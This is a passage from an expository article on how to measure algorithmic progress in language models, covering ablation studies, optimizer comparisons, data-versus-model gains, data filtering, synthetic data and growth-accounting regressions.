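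| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 0.074 | 1.42 | 0.044 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 0.074 | 1.35 | 0.144 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| All three, measured together | 3.48 | 0.143 | 1.80 | 0.255 |
| All three, predicted from separate results | 3.65 | 0.153 | 1.92 | 0.198 |

The predictions multiply the gains and add the drops in loss. In compute-equivalent terms, they are within 7% of the measured results, and the table suggests that the difference is only noise. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation in an order that suits the memory of a graphics chip, so it should not affect learning. Its apparent gain of 1.06 on the smaller model roughly indicates how much these figures vary by chance.

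On the larger model, the same runs give a different result when measured by loss, with the joint improvement well above the sum of the separate ones. Rotary encoding lowered the loss three times as much as LayerNorm did, yet it has the smaller compute-equivalent gain. The larger model's results need some caution, however, because a model with sparse attention (in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones) ended with a lower loss than the baseline but is listed with a gain of 0.96. By the study's own definition, its gain should have been above 1.

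An experiment can show a component's effect only on the outcomes it measures. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, a speedup that the number of steps doesn't reflect. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, had gains of 0.67 on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the study's authors, calls it a "great example" of an innovation whose benefits appear only at scale. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, objects that multi-query attention is meant to make a trained model more efficient to run, which the experiments didn't test. The objection seems right, because in the tests that introduced the technique, it reduced the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

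*Muon in Vision Transformers* (Southworth, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for image models trained with every combination of two optimizers and two ways of altering the training images. The optimizers were AdamW and Muon, a newer one that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across its directions. One way of altering the images distorts them randomly and erases patches, and the other mainly blends pairs of images and their labels. The scores below are accuracies on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, with rare and common classes counting equally.

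| Optimizer | Neither | Distortion only | Mixing only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 25.5 | 28.9 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Muon | 31.5 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 37.7 |

Replacing AdamW with Muon and both mixing and distorting the images raises accuracy by 12.2 points. Replacing Muon with AdamW in the final system lowers accuracy by 21.4 points, or 175% of that gain, while replacing AdamW with Muon in the original system raises it by 6.0 points, or 49%. Over all three components, the removals sum to about 225% of the gain and the additions to 18%. With three components, unlike with two, these sums don't have to average 100%. Mixing lowers accuracy with AdamW and raises it with Muon, whether or not the images are also distorted, so no rescaling of accuracy could make the effects additive.

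### Why optimizers are hard to isolate

How much an optimizer helps depends on the network it trains. Adam makes transformers more efficient to train, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that the developers of most leading LSTMs preferred plain SGD or RMSProp, an older method. According to *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026), a change as small as replacing the ReLU activation function with GeLU is enough to shift the advantage toward Adam.

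Adam's measured advantage over SGD depends on the batch size, the amount of data the model processes between updates. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, found that Adam improves as batches get larger, while SGD benefits much less. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning both optimizers. SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences, although researchers had long thought it unsuitable for transformer language models, and fell behind with larger batches. A model with a billion parameters, trained on batches of 16, did slightly better with SGD.

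Part of the reason is that a fixed number of tokens allows fewer updates when the batches are larger. At a batch size of 1,024, the model gets one sixteenth as many updates as at 64. Adam can compensate by making more progress with each update, but SGD mostly can't. When Srećković's team fixed the batch size and trained for longer, SGD gradually caught up. Adam's advantage on a fixed amount of data therefore comes largely from its better use of large batches, which developers need to spread training across many chips. The resulting progress is hard to divide between the optimizer and the hardware.

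Which of the newer optimizers works best also depends on batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared five on 1.7 billion tokens, tuning each separately at each batch size. SOAP, which like Muon works on whole matrices, had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens it came third, and its loss was 0.021 higher than that of Shampoo, another whole-matrix optimizer.

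Such reversals can occur even when both methods are well tuned, because faster progress can come with more noise. Each update follows the gradient, a noisy estimate of the slope of the loss. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 0.01 in some direction. With a step size of 0.1, SGD removes 0.1% of the remaining error per update. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature, so it removes 10%, but it also magnifies the noise 100 times. A batch 10,000 times larger cuts the noise by a factor of 100 and allows far fewer updates from the same data, and both changes favor Newton's method. Dang and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently large data budget there is a simple problem on which SGD wins with the smallest batch and Newton's method wins with the largest, even when both use the best possible step size and momentum.

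Tuning still matters a great deal in practice. Developers of new optimizers have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Using the same settings for every optimizer doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, one of the alternatives, and 0.1 for AdamW.

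Small errors in loss become large errors in compute-equivalent gain. If loss falls as compute to the power −α, a small proportional change in loss corresponds to a change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that α can be as low as 0.05 for language models. A 2% difference in loss then looks like a 40% difference in compute, so an optimizer with slightly wrong settings can easily lose its whole advantage.

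This may explain why careful studies disagree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and ranked AdEMAMix and MARS, two modified versions of Adam, above Muon. Wen's team ranked Muon above MARS. Wen's team suspects that batch size is the main reason for the difference, since Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

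The decline to 1.1 is also in dispute. Qiu's team kept an advantage of nearly 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo up to 1.4 billion parameters by using specific rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay with model size. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, but Muon's settings could still have been worse. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon gives a speedup of about 10% with ordinary weight decay, but 20–30% if the size of each parameter matrix is held fixed instead.

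### Should the other components be retuned?

After removing a component, a researcher can leave everything else alone, retune the numerical settings, or redesign the rest of the system. In the plant experiment, replacing Muon with AdamW and changing nothing else lowers the score by 21.4 points. But AdamW does better without image mixing, and someone who had to use it would notice this and turn mixing off. AdamW then scores 28.9, so doing without Muon lowers the score by only 8.8 points.

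The more the researcher can adjust, the smaller the measured contribution. Write P(1, s) for performance with the component and settings s, and P(0, s) for performance without it. If s* are the best settings with the component, the two measures are

Change nothing else: P(1, s*) − P(0, s*)

Retune: P(1, s*) − max P(0, s), taking the maximum over s

Apart from noise, the second can't be larger than the first, because keeping s* is always an option. This holds only if the full system was well tuned. Redesigning other components adds more options.

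An experiment that removes one component measures different things depending on what else changes. If nothing else changes, it measures how much the present system relies on the component, which an engineer needs to know to predict the effect of switching it off. If developers retune the settings, it measures the loss when they have to do without the component but can adapt to its absence. If they redesign the whole system, it measures how much the component adds to the best system anyone could build without it. This is closer to what people usually mean by the value of an invention, but it is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can search every possible system.

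As with the LSTM, a historical attribution may instead need the old component as people tuned it at the time. But if "without the new optimizer" means AdamW with GPT-3's settings, a new optimizer can get credit for a doubling of speed that AdamW's users could have had by changing one setting, and some of the progress would really be due to better tuning. Even modern tuning may not be optimal. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better LSTM settings might still exist, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

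What counts as a setting isn't always obvious. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with Muon, using batches twice as large as for AdamW. Muon still achieved lower training loss and better benchmark scores. A comparison at equal batch sizes would have missed part of Muon's advantage, because Muon tolerates batches too large for AdamW.

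The result also depends on which resource the comparison holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beats AdamW in all 20 comparisons of test loss on equal data. With equal training time, Muon leads on images and AdamW leads on language, because the standard version of Muon is slow. Muon also loses more performance without tuning. With settings picked at random from a prepared list, it is expected to fall 13.7% short of the best available result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A developer who can make only one attempt might reasonably choose AdamW.

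### What ablation establishes well

Ablation is useful because the researcher decides what changes. The two runs differ only in one component and whatever the researcher chose to retune, whereas GPT-3 and a later model differ in hundreds of ways. An ablation is therefore good evidence that the component caused the difference in results for that system, at that scale and on that measure.

The direction of an effect is often easier to establish than its size. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.44 from rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues got 1.87 on one model and 1.35 on another, and an earlier analysis put it at 10–30%. These experiments used different models and comparisons, but all found that rotary encoding helps.

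Ablations are also useful for ruling out large claims. Wen and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence against a general twofold speedup from the optimizers they tested, at least for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, though the exact advantage is still disputed. None of the changes that Gundlach's team tested within the transformer was worth as much as a factor of 2 by itself.

The best experiment for measuring the total effect of several changes is to revert them all together, as in the Retro Transformer, because it doesn't require assuming that the gains multiply. The result of 1.33 or 2.7 is imprecise, but even the higher figure is below the 3.55 that comes from multiplying the separate gains. This result comes from tiny models, though, and an innovation like the transformer may produce much larger gains at larger scale.

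## Can the gain from better data be separated from the gain from better models?

Most ablations hold the training data fixed, so they can't be used to measure the gain from better data. For data selection, Gundlach and colleagues took an estimate of at most a factor of 3 from earlier papers, but thought it too uncertain to include in their total. Measuring the gain directly requires training both old and new models on both old and new data.

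Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gain from data from the gain from models for 2019 to 2025. For each year they chose one open model recipe (architecture, optimizer, initialization and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The developers of newer datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb scraped far more of the internet and trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

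Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, using a single random seed (which sets the starting parameters, among other things). They also trained models on budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three seeds, to see how performance grows with compute. They tuned the learning rate, because a badly chosen one would make an old recipe look worse than it was. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks mostly made up of multiple-choice questions.

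At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain was 12.0× from better data and 3.7× from better models. Patel and Han report this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, the gain from data is only 1.9 times as large.

They caution that the models are small, that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and that the experiment covers only pretraining. They also don't conclude that model research was unimportant, since much of it made larger training runs possible. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for bad text.

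The small budgets also mean that the experiment mostly compares what the datasets contain, and measures little of the benefit of the newer ones being bigger. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train on about 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply without repetition.

### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han say that the gains from data and models are mostly independent, so a better model recipe doesn't need a particular dataset to be useful. Their evidence is that a linear model, in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points, explains 88% of the variance in scores across the grid.

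Patel and Han's separate compute-equivalent gains correspond to 1.51 times a year for better data and 1.24 times a year for better models. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 1.88 times a year, or about 44 times over six years. But when Patel and Han measured the joint improvement directly, they got 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only 15 times over six years.

Suppose that the separate gains start from the 2019 system and that the joint gain really is 15 at the same budget. The logarithmic shares then depend heavily on the order:

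| | Gain if first | Share if first | Gain if last | Share if last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better data | 12.0 | 92% | 4.0 | 52% |
| Better models | 3.7 | 48% | 1.25 | 8% |

If the separate gains instead measure what happens when one side of the 2025 system reverts to 2019, "first" and "last" are swapped, but the shares stay the same. Either way, data gets more than half, so the experiment is good evidence that data contributed more than models at this scale. It is much weaker evidence for any particular share.

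The scores can be nearly additive even though the joint gain is a third of the product of the separate gains, partly because explaining 88% of the variance is not a demanding test. In a hypothetical 7×7 grid, the logarithm of effective compute rises steadily with each year of data and each year of models, with separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 and a joint gain of 15. If scores are proportional to that logarithm, an additive model still explains 97% of their variance. Most cells are far from the corner where both the data and the models are new, so the shortfall there has little effect on the overall fit.

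The other 12% of the variance in the real grid could be interaction or noise, and with one run per cell there is no way to tell which. A shared seed can be misleading. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) removed some of a model's attention terms and kept the same seed, but the smaller model drew its random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 tensors (blocks of parameters) that the two models shared started with different values. The estimated interaction between architecture and data was −0.69. Copying the starting values across changed the estimate to +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

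Converting scores to compute can also create a discrepancy. Suppose the scores are exactly additive. If the 2019 system's score rises by the same number of points with every doubling of compute, the gains multiply to 44. If its score instead rises in direct proportion to compute, the increases add, and the joint gain is 1 + 11.0 + 2.7, or 14.7, which is almost exactly the measured figure. Scores can accelerate like this when models are just starting to do better than chance, because the first few points take a lot of compute and later points take less. They are unlikely to do so over a 15-fold range of compute, though, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

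Finally, the grid and the separate gains come from different budgets, and an annual rate averaged over several noisy years may not match the change between the first and last years. These complications don't change the practical advice to avoid multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

### Better data for what?

Patel and Han used benchmarks because loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets. Some text is easier to predict. A model trained and tested on legal boilerplate will have a lower loss than one trained and tested on poetry, even if it has learned less. Filtering causes the same problem, because removing garbled pages leaves text that is easier to predict. In the scaling law, each dataset has its own value of E and its own slope.

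Researchers can compare models trained on different data by testing them all on the same outside text, but this favors models whose training data resembles that text. OpenAI compared 13 of its base models by their loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Training on more code would lower the loss on code even if nothing else improved, so the acceleration alone doesn't show whether data, compute or algorithms were responsible.

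Benchmarks have the same bias, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures how large it can be. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmarks' training questions, after removing overlaps with the test questions, and trained models on the highest-ranked documents. Over more than 500 models, this gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7 over unfiltered data and 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset. The models did best on the targeted benchmarks, at some cost to their broader abilities. Models trained to target 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat those trained on the usual datasets, so the gain wasn't entirely narrow.

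Developers also target benchmarks without saying so. DCLM-Baseline's developers trained its classifier to recognize good text, using Reddit explanations and a set of instructions and answers as examples. They chose these examples by trying out candidates and comparing benchmark scores. Many newer datasets were built by similar trial and error, whereas OpenWebText mainly selected pages that Reddit users liked. Some of the factor of 12.0 therefore probably comes from a better match between the data and the benchmarks. That is real progress for anyone who wants a model to answer such questions, but a test on poetry or old forum posts might have given a much smaller number.

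### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Before this experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that data deserved most of the credit, in an essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong as *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. He thinks the term "algorithmic progress" makes people imagine a stream of clever new algorithms, when much of what it covers is better data.

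One of Millidge's examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 with practically the same architecture and training setup. Another is that AI companies pay huge sums for data. The labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it for questions and worked answers written by experts. Millidge compares the resulting gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the 20th century. On this view, the newer models resemble students coached intensively for the exam, and Llama 2 might still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

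The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's dataset was also much bigger, and training a model of a given size on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge suggested a better test, training architectures from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, and bet that the data would matter more. Patel and Han's grid is close to that test, and at its small scale the data did matter more.

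Anson Ho of Epoch AI agrees better data could account for most of the gains. Ho's best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, which would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' architectures don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. But Ho doubts data fully explains it either, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

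Better data is an especially poor explanation for progress measured by loss. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Ho's earlier paper with Besiroglu measured progress by perplexity, and argues that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed set of text. Gundlach's team also used loss. The person who posted Millidge's essay on LessWrong first cited that team's results in support, then added a correction saying they had misread the results. The results based on loss and those based on benchmarks could both be right if data contributes little to progress in loss but a great deal to progress on benchmarks.

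Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the calculations more efficiently and 8 from better data. Patel and Han's measurements also put data ahead of learning algorithms, but by much more. Byrnes's estimate isn't independent support for theirs, since he chose factors that would multiply to 600.

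An argument in the comments on Byrnes's post shows why such guesses are hard to check. A commenter notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of public models from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. DeepMind's paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain this, and the commenter sees it as a large gain made without distillation or specially targeted data. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either could be right, because DeepMind's data and methods both differed from those of the other developers. Training the public models on Gopher's data would help settle the question, but that dataset is private.

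### Filters that help small models and hurt large ones

Patel and Han's suspicion that large models need less careful filtering has some experimental support. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the text. It was the one for DCLM-Baseline, which comes from DataComp-LM, a project for comparing ways of selecting data. The team trained every model for many passes over its data and compared the average loss on three outside collections of text.

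On a sample of 670 million tokens, a model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any of the filtered versions after enough training. Adding documents with their words in random order also hurt the smallest model but eventually helped the 330-million-parameter one. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can still learn from such documents which words tend to occur together, and can keep this separate from its knowledge of normal text.

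The effect of filtering therefore changes sign as models grow. As with the effect of mixing images in the plant experiment, no change of measurement scale can make it additive. A statement such as "filtering was worth a factor of 3" is incomplete without a model size.

The reversal is a long way off for the largest models. With a billion-parameter model, raw text overtook filtered text after about one pass through the data when the pool held 670 million tokens, three passes when it held 2 billion and ten when it held 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and predict that raw text will beat RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at about 10³⁰ FLOP. This is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for the largest current pretraining runs. They acknowledge that synthetic data or other architectures could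 change the result.

At more ordinary scales, filtering still helps, but the best filter gets looser as compute grows. In the benchmark-matching experiments, the researchers estimated that the best filter would keep the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³. Their method kept an advantage of 1.8 to 2.8 over strong existing datasets at every budget they tested, up to 10²² FLOP.

The gain of 12.0 need not shrink at larger scale, because newer datasets are bigger as well as cleaner, and size matters more as budgets grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 41 trillion tokens, so a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it about 4,500 times. Earlier research found diminishing returns after about four repetitions. A model trained on OpenWebText alone would probably level off well before it matched a modern one, and the compute-equivalent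 gain from newer data would then have no finite value. Patel and Han's experiment mostly measures the benefit of cleaner text, which may shrink with scale even as the benefit of having more text grows.

### When models make the data

Synthetic data, text that one model generates for training another, is even harder to classify. Patel and Han didn't test it, although they note that AI companies use it widely and that progress in pretraining could stall if it doesn't work well.

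The two gains are hard to separate partly because synthetic data takes compute to make. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) stretched a limited supply of text by having a model with 1.7 billion parameters write up to 16 paraphrases of each document. It left the compute used for this out of training compute, because paraphrasing can happen separately from training. That is reasonable for studying how to use scarce text, but the omitted compute is substantial. By the counting rule behind C ≈ 6ND, generating a token takes about 3.4 × 10⁹ operations, more than the 2.2 × 10⁹ needed to train a model of 370 million parameters on that token once. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from the training runs alone would therefore credit data with some of what the extra compute achieved.

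Distillation has the same problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the small model's training, this looks like a more than 30-fold gain. If BERT's training compute is included, the total is 103% of the original, so there is no gain. If ten small models learn from the same large one and its training compute is split equally among them, each takes about 13%, a gain of roughly 8-fold. All three figures are correct, but the first applies to a company that already has the large model and the second to a company starting from nothing.

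Byrnes counts distillation as better data and thinks it is the main reason that the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A commenter objects that distillation is an algorithm, and that inventing it should have produced a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answers that costs would still keep falling, because a better teacher model lets a smaller student model reach the same score.

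The same commenter would count all gains from synthetic data as algorithmic, since better algorithms produce better synthetic text. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind Go program whose algorithm generated all its training games by playing against itself. Another commenter extends this to filtering, since a program selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, nanochat's training data. But if every improvement that software makes to a dataset counts as algorithmic, hardly any data progress is left to measure. It seems more useful to separate the effect of the text from how people produced it. An experiment like Patel and Han's can measure that effect by giving the same text to different models.

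Even that approach helps little when a dataset works with only one method. For example, recent models learn from large collections of math and programming tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check answers and rewards the correct ones. The commenter points out that the tasks would have been useless before someone invented the method. The method is also useless without tasks, so whichever comes last gets credit for the entire gain.

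Distillation can also distort comparisons between companies. Microsoft AI (2026) developed its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", though it accepts that distillation is faster. A company that follows this principle will look less efficient, by the usual count of training compute, than one that distills a stronger model, even if its data and algorithms are just as good.

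## What can regressions on past models identify?

Patel and Han could train every combination of old and new because their models were tiny. Retraining a model as large as Gopher with the methods of 2012 is impractical, so researchers who want to explain progress at large scale have to use the models that developers happened to build. They collect each model's performance, size, training data and publication date, and fit a formula that predicts performance from the inputs. Later models usually do better than their inputs alone would predict, and the researchers call this trend algorithmic progress.

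### The residual method

The method comes from growth accounting in economics, which goes back to Robert Solow's work of 1957. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) places that work at the start of the literature on estimating production functions. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% a year, its capital by 4% and its labor by 1%. If 1% more capital raises output by 0.3% and 1% more labor raises it by 0.7%, growth in capital and labor explains 1.9 percentage points. The other 1.1 points are the residual, which economists usually call technical change.

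Solow could get the weights on capital and labor, such as 0.3 and 0.7, from outside the growth data. In a competitive market, firms pay for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output, so capital's share of national income shows how strongly output depends on capital. There is no such market for reductions in loss, so AI researchers have to estimate the effects of the inputs and the residual from the same data. This causes most of the method's problems.

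Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann's team and assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data. In year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀, a model has

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) effective parameters and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)) effective tokens.

If b is 0.7, for example, a token is worth twice as much as it was a year earlier. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives

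L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

The regression estimates the exponents α and β and the yearly coefficients αa and βb. Dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives a and b. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. In the published fit, βb is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so b is about 1.27. Since a is close to zero, the halving time is 0.55 years, or six to seven months.

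The data came from about 200 papers, which reported results for more than 400 models on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the information needed for the formula. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper, so that a paper with many similar models doesn't count too heavily.

Ho's team tried 15 versions of the formula. In some, the constants differ between text collections, and in some, progress in algorithms reduces only the parameters needed or only the data needed. They fitted each version with six strengths of regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, which gave 90 specifications. They compared these by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in loss among the left-out models. It sets E to zero because they could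 not estimate it well from the data.

In the preferred version, the halving time has a 90% confidence interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months and a median of 6.1. Across all versions, the median is 7.5 months and the interval runs from about 2 to 22 months. The paper's headline estimate is that compute requirements halve about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year, but the interval across all versions corresponds to yearly reductions of anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

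The earlier preprint by Ho and colleagues had a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, even though it was a 95% interval. That interval covered only the uncertainty within the preferred version of the model, while the final paper's also includes the disagreement between versions. The team also corrected some errors in the data, but that made little difference.

A halving time of 7.5 months, sustained from 2014 to 2023, compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that they don't directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. To observe one, they would need an early model trained with a huge amount of compute and a recent one that matched its performance with very little.

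The residual also includes anything else that changed over time and affected the scores. Newer models read longer passages at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho's team roughly estimates that the yearly reduction in loss from this change was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Splitting rare words into pieces cut the perplexity of one LSTM by 30% with no other change to the architecture. The estimated halving time also depends on how D is defined. It is 6.1 months if D is the number of distinct tokens in the dataset. If D is the number of tokens the model processed, counting repeats, the central estimate falls to 3.0 months, or to 1.7 if papers that don't report repeats are assumed to have none.

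### Compute and dates rose together

To separate the effect of compute from the effect of the date, a regression needs models whose compute budgets were unusual for their time, such as recent models trained on the small budgets of earlier years or old models trained on large ones. There are few such recent models and practically no such old ones, because budgets grew as algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations.

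To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the natural logarithm of loss falls by 0.1 a year, training compute grows fourfold a year, and every model lies exactly on both trends. If loss falls as compute to the power −k, compute explains k × ln 4 of the yearly fall, and the date explains the rest.

| Exponent k | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall left for algorithms | Compute-equivalent gain per year |
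| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.072 | 37× |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 7.0× |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 1.8× |
| 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.003 | 1.04× |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. The regression can determine how fast loss fell while compute and algorithms improved together, but not how fast it would have fallen with either alone. Real models scatter around the trend, and the estimate of k depends entirely on that scatter. A small error in k also changes the result a lot, because k determines both how much progress is left to attribute to algorithms and how much compute that progress is equivalent to.

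The same thing happens with real data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, mostly from 2023 onward. They assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To avoid confusing the effect of compute with that of algorithms, they estimated k within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. They also tried estimating k from all models with known compute, and fitting compute and date together in an ordinary regression.

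| Source of k | k | Reduction in compute needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 family | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× |
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| All models, with date in the regression | about 0.12 | 20× |

Pooling all the models without their dates makes the estimate of k too high, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, and the regression attributes the effects of both to compute. The family method avoids this, but it relies on three families of four models each, which give different estimates. The paper's central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

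### A theorem from economics

Economists worked on a version of this problem decades ago. It involves the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and the bias of technical change, which is whether new technology favors one input over the other. The key result comes from Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*. As Oberfield and Raval summarize it, a time series of output, inputs and marginal products can't identify the elasticity. (An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it.)

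Suppose capital per worker doubles over some period, and the marginal product of capital falls by half relative to that of labor. If the elasticity is 1, the extra capital explains the whole fall, so technical change favored neither input. If the elasticity is 0.5, the extra capital alone would have cut the ratio to a quarter, so technical change must have doubled it. Both histories produce the same data, and if technical change can take any path, some bias will make any given elasticity fit. According to Oberfield and Raval, economists need changes in input prices that are independent of the bias to estimate the elasticity.

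For language models, the inputs are parameters and data, and the bias is whether new methods save more parameters or more data. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, neither input's yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they refitted the formula to random resamples of their dataset, the coefficient for data tended to be lower when the one for parameters was higher, but the sum of the two was positive in about 95% of the resamples. Their dataset therefore contains some information about the total rate of progress but very little about whether that progress saved parameters or data.

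This resembles the theorem but doesn't follow from it. The theorem is about a single economy observed once at each date, and it allows technical change to follow any path. Ho's team had many models from each year and assumed that efficiency grows at a constant rate, so with enough data their formula could separate the two coefficients. But the answer would then depend on the same-year comparisons and the constant rate. Comparing models from the same year reveals the effect of their inputs only if their algorithms are equally good, and no economic or physical law requires the rate to be constant. Versions of the formula in which progress changes the exponents, so that scaling curves get steeper, predict the held-out models almost as well.

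Unlike economists studying a whole country, AI researchers can also fix the algorithm and vary the parameters and data themselves, as Hoffmann's team did. The changes in inputs are then independent of changes in technology.

### When developers with better algorithms choose different budgets

The regression treats all models from the same date as equally efficient. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers probably consider how good their algorithms are when they decide how much to scale up.

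Whitfill works out the consequences for data alone, assuming that the model is very large and that E is about zero. The true relationship is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here β_year is the yearly coefficient, and ε is how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the average for that date. The true rate of progress is g = β_year/β. The regression leaves out ε because nobody has measured it.

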